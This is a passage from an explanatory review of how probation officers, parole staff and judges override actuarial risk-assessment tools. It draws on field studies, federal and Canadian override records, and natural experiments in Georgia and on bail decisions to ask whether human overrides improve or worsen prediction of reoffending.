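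Staff had moved about 74 percent of low-risk cases, ranging from 41 to 98 percent across offices. Not all of the remaining 26 percent were discretionary overrides. For example, a statewide rule excluded people with a new charge, and some offices excluded people whose sentence a judge had deferred.

Some of the 74 percent did not really get lighter supervision either. One officer put a man on telephone monitoring and told him to keep coming in once a month. Another said of people with low scores, "of course we are not going to supervise them that way". One office made everyone on telephone monitoring come in monthly for a drug test. Anyone who studied the agency's data would see low-risk people on low-risk supervision and conclude that staff had followed the tool.

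Officers could affect the result by choosing which version of the tool to use, because the state had three and no statewide rule about which to use. One officer never used the shortest version because people could appear to have few needs on it, while the longer version picked up more.

### Vivid facts and averages

A forecast is an average over people the officer has never met, but the officer has interviewed the person being assessed and read the police reports about them. Psychologists have found that people tend to neglect the *base rate*, how common an outcome is in the whole group, when they have any other information. According to Harris, they may even prefer an irrelevant stereotype to it.

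Harris describes a 2005 experiment in which Hilton and colleagues gave clinical staff at a secure psychiatric hospital descriptions of two invented patients. One had a 24 percent chance of reoffending within ten years and the other 64 percent. Staff who saw relevant case history along with the figure tended to overestimate the risk, and they named the history as the strongest influence on their judgment. Harris thinks probation officers may make the same error, since the officer who uses the score has usually also done the interview and read the file. Much of that history is already in the score, so an officer who also reacts to it counts it twice.

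An officer in Viglione's study was taking over a man who had been doing well on telephone monitoring in another part of the state. She had been told that he heard voices, and she was not comfortable leaving him on it. His illness may have been a good reason for concern, but so far he had coped with the kind of supervision she thought unsuitable.

In *Individualizing Risk*, Werth (2017) observed how California parole staff assessed the people they supervised. The staff gave little weight to statistical tools and preferred to rely on experience, their feelings about a person and a moral judgment of his character. *Waste Managers?* (Lynch, 1998) cites earlier observations in several California probation departments, where officers also decided for themselves which cases were "serious" and which they could ignore. *Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2009) disputes the idea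 that risk tools have replaced much of probation staff's discretion.

Watching officers shows how much they rely on these impressions, but it can't show how much of an impression is useful information rather than noise.

### Who gets the blame

An officer who supervises a harmless man too closely will probably never find out, because when he doesn't reoffend, the supervision seems to have worked. But if an officer fails to foresee an offence, someone is harmed and the officer's name is in the file. During Viglione's fieldwork, a man on probation attacked local police and went on the run. Officers across the state worried about the colleague who supervised him and were relieved that he was not on their own caseload. Many expected the agency to leave them to defend their decisions alone if something similar happened to them.

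Judges added to the pressure. When a low-risk person committed a drink-driving offence, the judge and the prosecutor immediately asked why nobody had been doing drug tests. Another judge humiliated an officer in court for not acting sooner against a low-risk person, and her supervisor took her off the case so she would not have to face that judge again. Another supervisor explained telephone monitoring to all six judges in her area, but they did not consider it proper supervision.

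Fear of blame can greatly reduce the risk that an officer will tolerate. Suppose an officer feels that a missed offence would be 50 times worse for her personally than needless supervision. Her threshold for close supervision would then be a risk of about 2 percent. That is below the 5.0 percent rate in Philadelphia's low-risk group, so she would want even the average low-risk person closely supervised. She could therefore override nearly every low forecast even if her own risk estimates were perfectly calibrated.

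Harris cites a 1990 comparison of three jails that fits this explanation. Staff at two of the jails used the LSI-R and recommended a halfway house for 51 percent of the people they assessed. Staff at the third relied on their own judgment and recommended one for 16 percent. The jails may have held different kinds of people, so caution might not explain the whole difference.

News coverage can make the blame public. In the December 2026 issue of the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly*, Kelly Grehan considers how reporting on *serious further offences* (the British term for grave crimes by people under supervision) influences probation practice, and asks whether risk aversion and defensive practice now overshadow rehabilitation.

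Decision-makers can also use a score to protect themselves. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions while under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. If judges mention a score mainly when it supports caution, low scores will have less influence than high ones.

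In principle, an agency can take the blame instead of the officer. Viglione writes that policy should protect an officer who supervised someone as the rules required, but officers found it hard to believe they would face no repercussions. She adds that no policy can stop an officer from feeling personally responsible. Philadelphia's ban on discretionary overrides at least gave officers a good answer if asked why they had not supervised someone more closely.

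### Scores that don't explain themselves

Philadelphia's officers received a category without a reason, and a forecast made by a vote among 500 trees is hard to explain simply. In a 2004 survey that Harris describes, Heilbrun and colleagues asked American psychologists to compare six ways of reporting a person's risk of violence, and 256 of the 1,000 they contacted replied. A bare percentage was the least popular. When a case involved things that could change, such as drinking, the psychologists preferred a statement of what was driving the risk and what might reduce it. Harris suspects that probation officers feel the same, since their job is to do something about the risk.

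Judges in Pennsylvania received even less information. Since July 2020 the state's courts have had a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and type of offence to produce a score from 0 to 18. Judges never see the score, because the state's sentencing commission removed it and other details from the sentencing form after years of public criticism. For defendants at low or high risk, the form shows the words "Additional Information", which is a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing, but the judge cannot tell from the label whether the risk is low or high. For everyone in between, the form shows "NA".

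For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) approached 86 criminal judges and interviewed 15, in five counties, as well as probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Several asked her to show them where it appeared on the form. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

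Pruss found that judges refused the advice mainly because they had no use for it. Distrust of algorithms, which researchers usually blame for this kind of refusal, was mostly a secondary reason. Judges had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, judges could learn much the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks because of a computer program.

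Pruss's main finding seems solid, although she has campaigned against such technology and her response rate was low, at 17 percent. She thinks the judges who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, and the commission's own analysis also found that judges ordered reports about as often as before. The finding also matters for counting overrides, because a comparison of labels with orders would record a departure from the tool's advice even when the judge never noticed the label and so did not disagree with it.

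### The professional's role

About half of Pruss's judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity. One said in the first ten seconds of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges don't like being told what to do, though none thought this was true of themselves. Yet most of the judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than the tool does, and many wanted more data, including data on which sentences reduce reoffending. So pride is probably not the main reason they ignored the tool.

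Probation officers had more to lose, because a low score could end their contact with a person. One of Viglione's officers regretted that she could no longer draw up a plan with a low-risk man and ask him what he wanted. Another, on a home visit to someone else, did not recognise a man who greeted her until he explained that he was on her caseload. Losing contact also affects the forecasts, because officers learn much of their external information by talking to people. An agency that stops the visits will hear about fewer lost jobs and relapses among the people it has classed as low risk.

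Among the Australian staff, officers were more likely to depart from the tools if they had served longer or if they preferred to supervise people by reducing their opportunities to offend. Officers who favoured surveillance or rehabilitation were less likely to do so. Longer-serving officers may have become overconfident with experience, or they may have learned from it where a tool goes wrong. Schaefer and Williamson's survey is consistent with either explanation.

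### Workload and managers

A heavy workload can lead staff either to follow a score or to ignore it. The offices in Viglione's study that made most use of telephone monitoring had average caseloads of 99, against 82 in the others, and some officers there openly used it to reduce their caseloads. But officers also left people with less than six months to go on ordinary supervision, because enrolling them meant more paperwork than seeing them. Officers had previously seen low-risk people once every three months, but with telephone monitoring they had to check the system every week. When the system was new, some staff deleted the emails about people who had failed to call in.

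Emotionally exhausted staff in the Australian survey were about 2.5 times as likely to use the tools improperly, according to Colorado Probation. A feeling of personal accomplishment nearly halved the odds of manipulating information, but it also made staff more likely to decide what a person needed without consulting the assessment. These estimates are rough because the survey had only 75 respondents, and a bad tool may itself exhaust the staff who use it.

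Managers differed over whether officers should reduce supervision. In one of Viglione's offices, they scolded officers who had not moved their low-risk cases to telephone monitoring. Elsewhere, a supervisor refused to let an officer lower the supervision of a man convicted of a sexual offence, even though he was doing very well. Agency policy required closer supervision at first for everyone convicted of such offences (an upward policy override) and allowed officers to reduce it later. Officers rarely did, and Viglione never saw any of these people on telephone monitoring.

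In the American survey, staff's belief in the tools, the agency's monitoring and training, the fairness of its procedures and the confidence it showed in its tool all helped to explain who complied. Miller and Maloney present these as possible explanations, and a single survey cannot show what would happen if an agency changed one of them. Stricter monitoring might also backfire if managers count overrides but don't check the answers on the form, because an officer determined to get a different result would have a good reason to change the answers.

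### The staff's own case

The supervisor who turned down the request about the man convicted of a sexual offence argued that such a crime does far more harm to children, who had been the man's victims, but did not claim that he was likely to reoffend. Most risk tools estimate how likely an offence is and give little information about how serious it would be. Even Philadelphia's category of serious offences included both robbery and murder. A small chance of a terrible crime can justify more caution than a larger chance of a minor one, and a supervisor who acts on this is not necessarily wrong about the probability.

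Officers may also have duties to particular people. An officer in Viglione's study supervised a man convicted of murder who had scored low and was going to live in the same area as his victim's family. The family could not believe it. The officer put him on high-risk supervision with a GPS tracker, partly to give them peace of mind. A forecast covers offences against anyone and does not account for the fear of a family who might meet the man in the street. An officer who has spoken to them can reasonably think that their fear deserves separate weight.

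Sometimes staff know that the recommended supervision won't work for someone. An elderly woman on probation for stalking her priest was low risk and kept to herself, but her officer was sure that she would forget to make the calls required for telephone monitoring. Missed calls can put a person in breach of probation, so seeing her in the office may have been kinder, although it was against policy. Another officer had to put a man on telephone monitoring because he scored low for risk, even though he scored medium or high on several needs, including substance abuse. This left her little opportunity to help him.

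These are good reasons to depart from a recommended supervision level, but few of them show that the forecast was wrong. If the officer's aim is to reassure a family, the officer should record that as the reason and leave the man classified as low risk. Otherwise the agency will treat him as dangerous in later decisions that have nothing to do with the family. Supervising him more closely to reassure them also takes up his time and intrudes on his privacy, which is easier to justify if someone has to write the reason down and review it.

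Other reasons were weaker. Some officers kept low-risk people on ordinary supervision because they owed fines or had no steady job. One man said he earned good money cutting hair, but his officer did not count that as employment. Another officer admitted keeping people under closer watch when he had a "weird feeling" about them.

The man convicted of murder became a model probationer. His low score may have been right, or the tracker may have kept him out of trouble. Viglione could not have determined which, even across the whole caseload, because the agency did not give her access to data on the people under supervision. None of the other surveys and interviews compared staff's judgments with later offending, so they cannot show whether staff were right about risk.

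Agencies record what happened to people, but often not the officer's reason. In *Probation Quarterly*, Stephanie Fleming and Janna Broaddus examine how automated systems shape probation decisions, and argue that records should include the reasoning as well as the outcome. Their article's title, "Alert Reviewed. No Action", is an example of an entry that gives no reason. An officer who knew that a man had missed a call because he was in hospital could write it, and so could one who was clearing a hundred alerts before going home.

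## Agency records: overrides compared with later arrests

If an agency keeps both the tool's original risk level and the level an officer chose instead, researchers can wait a year or two and see which better predicted new offences. They have done this with records from the US federal system, Ontario, Québec, Ohio and Minnesota, and have usually found that the original level did. But they also have to allow for the supervision effect, since an override changes how closely officers watch someone.

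### The federal records

The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers 259,571 people on federal supervision in the United States, all first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. It compares the risk levels these people got from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), the federal tool, with the levels officers substituted. Officers score 15 predictors, for a total between 0 and 18. A total of 5 or less is low risk, 6 to 9 is low/moderate, 10 to 12 is moderate and 13 or more is high.

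Under federal policy, officers were supposed to keep overrides rare. The policy allowed policy overrides for people who had been convicted of sexual offences, were persistently violent, had a severe mental illness, or were young with a long record. Officers had to justify a discretionary override fully in writing. A supervisor had to approve both kinds of override.

Officers overrode the risk level of 27,480 people, or 10.6 percent. Of these overrides, 12,321 were policy overrides for sexual offences, 1,931 were other policy overrides and 13,228 were discretionary. About 99 percent of the overrides raised the person's level, and 62 percent of the people whose level was overridden ended up at high risk. The tool had rated about 22,000 people as high risk, and officers lowered the level of only 33 of them.

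The researchers then looked for new arrests within 24 months. They left out arrests for technical violations (breaches of supervision rules, such as missing an appointment) because closer supervision uncovers more of them. Of the people with overrides, 15.0 percent had a new arrest, compared with 18.9 percent of the whole sample. The lower figure is not surprising, since nearly half of the people with overrides had started at low risk.

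Among people with overrides, the original levels had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the officers' levels. AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides and from 0.63 to 0.60 for policy overrides based on violence, mental illness or youth. It fell most for sexual-offence overrides, from 0.66 to 0.51, which is barely better than guessing.

The drop to 0.51 comes mostly from how AUC is calculated. Officers put 93 percent of this group at high risk, and when two people share a level, AUC counts the pair as half right, the same as a guess. If officers had put everyone at high risk, AUC would have been 0.5. Even if none of the 819 people they placed lower had later been arrested, it would have reached only about 0.54. Any rule that treats a class of people alike will score poorly on AUC, whatever the reason for the rule.

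Under federal policy, the high level for sexual offences was also meant to be temporary. Officers were supposed to start people there, investigate, and then lower the level of anyone who turned out not to be especially dangerous. The 0.51 therefore reflects a precaution more than a considered forecast. The policy changed after the study period, and officers now finish the investigation before assigning a level.

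The discretionary figures have a different problem, which is that AUC doesn't measure whether these people were more dangerous than others with the same scores. An officer who raises someone's level usually believes they are. If officers had moved all of these people up by exactly one level, their order would not have changed and AUC would have stayed at 0.67, whether or not the officers were right. AUC fell to 0.63 because officers moved some people further than others. A quarter of the low-risk people with discretionary overrides went up two or three levels, and overall the uneven moves made the ranking worse.

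A better test uses the whole caseload, including people whose level stayed the same. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), an earlier study from the same federal office, gives enough detail for this test. It followed 58,524 people for a year after their first assessment. The AUC calculated from its figures is about 0.70 for the original levels and 0.67 for the levels after overrides. The drop is small because more than nine in ten people kept their original level.

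Overrides had a larger effect on the high-risk group, which doubled from about 3,350 people to about 6,700. The share of the group with a new arrest within a year fell from 32 percent to about 21.5 percent, barely above the 21 percent among people the tool had placed at moderate risk.

### Whether closer supervision explains the result

An officer could reply that the people who moved up really were dangerous, but stayed out of trouble because of the extra supervision.

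Cohen and colleagues answer this objection by noting that the total arrest rate is 15.0 percent under both sets of levels. The rates have to match, because both cover the same 27,480 people after the same supervision, and relabelling people does not change how many of them police arrested. If closer supervision had prevented a thousand arrests, those arrests would be missing from both totals, so the equal rates do not show whether it prevented any.

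The 2020 study also has a matched comparison, which looks more promising. The researchers paired people who had overrides with others of similar age, sex, race, federal district and PCRA scores whose risk levels had stayed the same. Using regression, which compares groups while holding other factors constant, they found that the odds of a new arrest were more than 50 percent lower for people with overrides. They concluded that officers' fears about these people had not come true.

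The regression also controls for the supervision level after the override, so it compares low-scoring people whom officers moved to high risk with people whose scores put them there. The low-scoring group should have a lower arrest rate even if the officers' decisions were unrelated to how dangerous these people were. The result shows that they were less likely to be arrested than people with high-risk scores, but not how they compare with other low-scoring people. It also cannot separate their risk from the effect of supervision.

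Converting the published odds into approximate arrest rates for the matched people without overrides allows a fairer comparison. At low risk, about 6.5 percent of them had a new arrest within two years, compared with 7.4 percent of the people with discretionary overrides who had started at that level. The rates were about 17 percent without overrides and 20.6 percent with them at low/moderate risk, and about 27 and 29.3 percent at moderate risk.

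So the people officers singled out were arrested slightly more often than similar people with similar scores. The comparison is rough because a few people with overrides had no match, but it suggests that officers were noticing something. They greatly overstated its importance, though. Moving someone from low to low/moderate means treating a risk of 6.5 percent as if it were 17 percent, when the actual figure was 7.4 percent. At the two higher levels, the actual difference was between a quarter and a third of what a one-level move implies.

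These rates still include any benefit from the extra supervision. The 2016 study is more useful here because it also counted how often officers were in contact with each person or with others such as relatives, employers and treatment providers. The table compares people who stayed at their original level with people whom officers moved to high risk for any reason.

| Original level | Contacts a month, level unchanged | New arrest within a year, level unchanged | Contacts a month, moved to high | New arrest within a year, moved to high |
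|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 4.0% | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 1.7 | 10.9% | 3.3 | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 21.0% | 3.7 | 21.0% |
| High | 3.3 | 32.0% | – | – |

Low-risk people had almost the same arrest rate whether their officers made one contact a month or three. Among people who had about three or more contacts a month, the rate rose with their original risk scores, from 4.2 to 32 percent.

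This rules out the strongest version of the officers' reply, that the low-risk people moved to high risk were as dangerous as the tool's own high-risk group. For that to be true, close supervision must have cut their arrests by nearly 90 percent. Yet the high-risk group had just as much contact, and about a third of them still had a new arrest.

A more modest version is harder to dismiss. If the low-risk people whom officers moved up were a fifth more likely than other low-risk people to offend, and supervision removed the difference, the table would look the same. It would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to cancel out at all three levels, but small effects could do so without anyone noticing. There is also some room for chance, since the arrest rate for all 2,558 low-risk people whose level officers raised was about 4.1 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points.

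The same pattern appears in arrests for violence, which officers presumably worry about more than minor offences. Among people the tool rated low risk, 0.6 percent of those who stayed at low were arrested for violence within a year, the same share as among those moved to high. Among people it rated moderate risk, both figures were 5.3 percent. Among those it rated high risk, the figure was 8.7 percent.

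Supervision is a more plausible explanation for the sexual-offence overrides, because people with those overrides also got far more treatment. Among low-risk people, 81 percent of those with a sexual-offence override received treatment under a probation contract, for drug use, mental health or sexual offending, compared with 23 percent of those with a discretionary override and 10 percent of those with no override. If treatment works, some of the people with sexual-offence overrides may have offended less because of it.

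Other federal evidence suggests that extra supervision does little for low-risk people. Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp (2016) concluded in *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* that a policy of supervising such people more lightly had not compromised community safety. Closer supervision was therefore probably not preventing many offences. In the 2016 override study, the overrides added roughly 6,700 contacts a month, and officers could have spent that time on other people.

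The bias could also run the other way. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) cites research suggesting that young people can become more criminal if an agency treats them as riskier than they are. An officer who raised such a person's risk level would then seem to have been right because the override had caused harm. Random assignment would settle the matter, but agency records usually offer, at best, a natural experiment such as one on parole in Georgia.

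### The few people officers moved down

Downward overrides are so rare that the federal research covers them only briefly. In the 2020 study, officers used discretionary overrides to move 175 people to low risk, most of them from low/moderate. Within two years, 9.7 percent of the 175 had a new arrest, compared with 20.6 percent of everyone who started at low/moderate and received a discretionary override.

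Closer supervision can't explain that difference, because these people had moved to lighter supervision. Officers may lower someone's level only when they have a very good reason, because they know a mistake could bring them trouble. Or they may have mostly chosen people who had only just missed the low category, whose forecast risk was already lower than that of the rest of their level. The evidence is weak, with only about 17 arrests among the 175 people.

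Staff who are willing to lower people's risk levels are not necessarily more accurate. Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018) covers a Canadian sample of 3,646 people, in which staff made 237 overrides and lowered the person's level in 144 of them. Cohen and colleagues report that AUC still fell among the people with overrides.

### The reasons officers recorded

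Federal officers had to justify discretionary overrides in writing, so the records also show what they thought the tool had missed. Cohen and colleagues classified the reasons in 11,502 cases, some of which had more than one. Officers cited drug or alcohol problems most often, in 25.1 percent of cases. They cited mental health in 14.2 percent, and failure to comply with supervision and a history of violence in 12.4 percent each. Past sexual offending, criminal history, electronic location monitoring and being new to supervision each appeared in 8 to 10 percent of cases.

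The PCRA already covers several of these, with sections on criminal history, education and employment, drugs and alcohol, social networks, and attitudes. It scores non-compliance as part of criminal history. More than half of the recorded reasons concerned things the tool had measured. Cohen and colleagues call this double counting, and suggest that officers thought the tool gave these problems too little weight.

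An officer's reason for an override can overlap with a predictor and still add information. For example, a score for drug problems may be the same for a man who relapsed last week and one who last used drugs a year ago, so an officer who knows the difference has external information. If officers often had such information, the people they moved up would have been arrested much more often than others with the same score, but the actual difference was small.

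Other reasons for overrides could hardly distinguish one person from another. Being new to supervision, for example, is a poor reason to think someone more dangerous than the tool suggests, because many people are new to it at their first assessment. The 2016 study also listed reasons that do seem to draw on information outside the tool, such as gang involvement, unstable housing or poor physical health, but none appeared in more than 7 percent of discretionary overrides.

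Officers made some overrides for reasons unrelated to risk. In the 2016 study, officers cited location monitoring in 13 percent of discretionary overrides and fines or other payments in 10 percent. Both create work for an officer, and raising a person's level was a way to account for that work. Counting these overrides as failed predictions is a little unfair, since the officers may not have been making predictions.

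Officers also filed many policy overrides as discretionary. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten found that 45 percent of the 3,121 overrides filed as discretionary had a policy reason, such as a sexual offence or serious mental illness, and reclassified these before their analysis. In the 2020 study, which kept the officers' own labels, 36 percent of discretionary overrides had a policy reason. An agency that trusts these labels could misjudge how much its officers rely on their own judgment.

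Double counting can show up even without written reasons. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, studied 597 young people in Québec whom staff had assessed with the youth version of the Level of Service tools. Staff were more likely to raise the risk level of those who scored high on the tool's own sections for criminal history, friends, personality or attitudes.

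Officers may also use overrides when someone's score is close to a boundary between risk levels. Schmidt, Killen and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, examined 1,259 young people on probation. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.8 percent of them, more often when the young person's score was near the top of the moderate range. An officer who raises the level of someone scoring one point below the boundary barely disagrees with the score. The categories make the disagreement look bigger than it is, so a reviewer would need to see the scores too.

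### Results from other agencies

The federal findings come from researchers with a stake in the tool. Cohen and Lowenkamp worked for the office that runs the PCRA, and Lowenkamp had helped to build it. So it matters that studies of other tools in other places mostly agree with those findings.

| People assessed | Number | Share with an override | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | Generally worse |
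| Adults, Canada (Guay and Parent) | 3,646 | 6.5% | Worse among those with overrides |
| Young people, Ohio | 11,008 | 7% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
| Young people, Québec | 597 | 32.5% | No better |
| Young people with sexual offences, Canada | 204 | 74% | Worse |
| Young people with other offences, Canada | 184 | 41.6% | Worse |

The Ontario figures come from Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. Officers there used the province's own version of the Level of Service tools, and 94.1 percent of their overrides raised the person's risk level. Wormith received royalties from a related tool, so this study also has some conflict of interest.

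Two earlier Canadian studies reached similar results. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared 1,905 people convicted of sexual offences with 24,245 others. Officers overrode the risk level of 35.1 percent of the people convicted of sexual offences and 15.1 percent of the others, and prediction became worse for every kind of reoffending measured. *The predictive validity of the LS/CMI with Aboriginal offenders in Canada* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2015) found that overrides significantly weakened prediction for both 1,692 Aboriginal people and 24,758 others. The two studies' samples are almost the same size and probably contain many of the same people, so the results should not count as independent confirmations.

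The weakest result is from Ohio. McCafferty found that the original levels predicted better than the adjusted ones, but according to Cohen and colleagues the difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Overrides had changed the level of only 7 percent of the young people, so even very bad overrides would have had little effect on a figure for the whole group. The Ohio study is therefore weak evidence either way on whether overrides do harm.

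The two groups in the last rows of the table come from a 2016 study by Schmidt and other colleagues. Every override in that study raised the young person's level. When staff raise the level of three-quarters of a group, the new levels are unlikely to distinguish its members, as with the federal sexual-offence overrides.

The table also shows how much override practice varies. Tool developers have suggested overriding no more than 10 percent of assessments, and perhaps only 2 or 3 percent, but Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody had worked out the best rate. A low rate doesn't guarantee good overrides, since Guay and Parent found that risk levels predicted less accurately after overrides in an agency where staff changed only 6.5 percent of them.

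### Sexual reoffending

Most of these studies count arrests or convictions of any kind, but an officer who raises the risk level of a man convicted of a sexual offence is worried that he will commit another. A man who is unlikely to steal or fight may still be more likely than others to commit a sexual offence. The two federal studies do not report sexual offences separately, so they can't show whether officers were right about that risk.

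In Orton's master's thesis on the same Ontario records, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), the original levels predicted general, violent and non-violent reoffending significantly better than the officers' levels among people convicted of violent or sexual offences. The thesis gives officers some support on sexual reoffending, which their levels predicted slightly better, though not by a statistically significant amount. Only 3.3 percent of the sample had been convicted of sexual offences, and sexual reoffending is rare, so a real but modest advantage could be hard to detect.

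By contrast, two other studies found that overrides made predictions of sexual reoffending worse. One, the 2016 study by Schmidt and colleagues, was small. The other comes from Minnesota, where prison staff often change the risk level that a man gets from a tool built to predict sexual reoffending. Rocque's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* examined 650 people released in 2012 and found that staff overrides made prediction significantly worse.

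The difference between Ontario and Minnesota may come from the tools. Ontario's tool covers crime in general, so its total score may not reflect well the fact that a man's offence was sexual, which an officer can take into account. Minnesota's tool already targets sexual reoffending, so staff have less to add. If that is right, an agency worried about sexual offences would do better to add a specialised tool than to move everyone convicted of one to high risk.

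### Adjusting a score with a second instrument

In all these studies, staff were free to decide how much a fact should count. The Ontario thesis lists Hanson and colleagues (2007) among earlier researchers who found that adjusted scores predicted less well than unadjusted ones. But an agency can also adjust a forecast with a second instrument that researchers have tested.

*The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally* (2011) reports such a test of three scales for people convicted of sexual offences, using 20 samples with 7,491 people in all. The two Static scales were about equally accurate, and both did better than the RRASOR. Nearly all the scales still added something to the others, so a second scale can improve a forecast even when it is less accurate on its own.

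It was not always obvious how to use the extra information, however. Among people with the same scores on the other scales, those with high RRASOR scores were less likely to commit violent crimes or new crimes in general. An officer who saw three scores, one of them very high, would naturally raise the forecast, which would have been a mistake when predicting violence. Someone has to estimate each scale's weight from past cases, and sometimes that weight is negative.

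*Structured professional judgment* is a compromise between the two approaches, in which the assessor considers each item on a fixed list of risk factors but then reaches an overall rating without a formula. Orton and colleagues cite several studies in which these ratings predicted reoffending, and a large body of research up to 2017 suggests that they predict reoffending in general about as well as statistical tools do. Some of the problem with overrides may therefore come from the way staff make them. An officer making an override usually starts from one worrying fact and may overlook reassuring factors that a fixed list would make them consider.

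Adding more information to a model does not always improve its predictions much. Police who respond to domestic abuse often use a standard questionnaire to grade the danger. Researchers found that these grades were less accurate than a simple rule based only on the overall rate of repeat abuse. Machine-learning models did better with the same answers, provided that missing a dangerous case counted as worse than a false alarm. Models that used two years of criminal history did better still, and adding the questionnaire answers helped very little. The researchers suggested using criminal histories to decide which calls to answer first, and designing a more sensitive questionnaire to identify the false alarms among them.

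## Natural experiments on overriding a recommendation

Researchers usually can't separate an officer's judgment of a person from the supervision effect using agency records alone. They sometimes can with a *natural experiment*, in which similar people happen to get different treatment for reasons unrelated to their risk.

A natural experiment can arise when a rota assigns cases to judges or officers by chance. They all receive a similar mix of people, so a lasting difference in their results must come from what they did. A cut-off score can also create a natural experiment. People who score 5 and 6 are nearly alike, but the tool may recommend ordinary supervision for the first and close supervision for the second. More rarely, a software fault shows staff the wrong score. Staff who still decide as the correct score would suggest must be relying on something other than the score on the screen.

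### Upward overrides on parole in Georgia

Georgia's parole tool scores people from 1 to 10. It recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10, but officers can override the recommendation. In the draft paper *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. Powell is a director at the state agency that supervises them. The main analysis covers 8,352 cases with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9) and counts any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour within three years. One table in the draft lists 1,254 upward overrides and 941 downward ones. Another swaps the two numbers, which fits the paper's averages for all cases better.

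People with upward overrides were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested again than people whose officers had followed the tool. The figure depends on which other factors the analysis held constant. Downward overrides made no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that upward overrides reduce reoffending, and that officers can lower other people's supervision without increasing reoffending.

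The design does not support the claim about upward overrides. Assamidanov and Powell say that officers were randomly assigned to people, but they don't describe how, and their main analysis doesn't use the random assignment. Random assignment makes officers' caseloads similar to each other, but the analysis compares the people an officer singles out with the rest of her caseload, and those two groups can still differ.

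A study that used the random assignment would compare whole caseloads. Suppose one officer raises the level of 20 people in every 100 and another raises 5. If 60 percent of the first caseload and 61 percent of the second have a new arrest, the 15 extra overrides prevented one arrest, or about 7 for every 100 overrides. This works only if the two officers supervise people in the same way apart from their overrides. A study could also use the cut-offs. Assamidanov and Powell checked 14 characteristics and found no significant differences between people just above and just below the cut-offs. Comparing these two groups, whatever their officers decided, would show the effect of recommending closer supervision, but the paper does not report that comparison.

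The people whom officers moved up had served about 2.5 years in prison on average, against 1.7 for people whose officers followed the tool. They also had more convictions for violence, but fewer past arrests for drugs and property crime. A violent record worries an officer, but someone whom police often arrest for drugs or theft may be more likely to be arrested again for any offence. When Assamidanov and Powell held criminal history constant, the difference shrank from 8.0 to 6.0 points, and facts missing from the data could account for more of it. The lowest estimate, 5.2 points, is not necessarily the most accurate, because it also holds constant things like drug tests and programme attendance, which happen after the override and may be part of its effect.

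Assamidanov and Powell accept that officers do not choose people for closer supervision at random. They argue that officers pick people who are more likely to reoffend, so the true benefit must be larger than it looks. But this assumes the officers were right about these people. If officers had instead picked people who were less likely to reoffend, the arrest rate would be lower even if closer supervision did nothing.

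Most of the difference also comes from moves from high to specialised supervision. Among people recommended for high supervision, 56.3 percent of those whom officers moved up had a new arrest, compared with 63.3 percent of those who stayed. For moves from standard to high, the figures were 51.8 and 54.5 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The result for downward overrides is more useful. The people whom officers moved down had more past felony arrests and parole revocations than the others, so officers were not just choosing easy cases. With all factors held constant, their rate of new arrests was between about 3 points lower and 1 point higher than the others' rate, within the margin of error. If the comparison is roughly fair, lighter supervision did little harm, which fits the federal evidence on low-risk people. This does not show that the people moved down were safe, since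 63 percent of them had a new arrest within three years.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Everyone in the Georgia study was living in the community, where police could arrest them. Bail judges, however, decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so nobody finds out whether he would have done either if released.

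Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people with low scores, but judges detain ten of them. Of the 90 released, nine commit an offence or miss court. If all 100 had been released, the rate would have been between 9 percent, if none of the ten had done so, and 19 percent, if all ten had. To work out how the tool would have performed without overrides, a researcher needs to know how many of the ten would have committed an offence or missed court.

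Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to estimate it. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large U.S. mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only when the new-arrest score is 6, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

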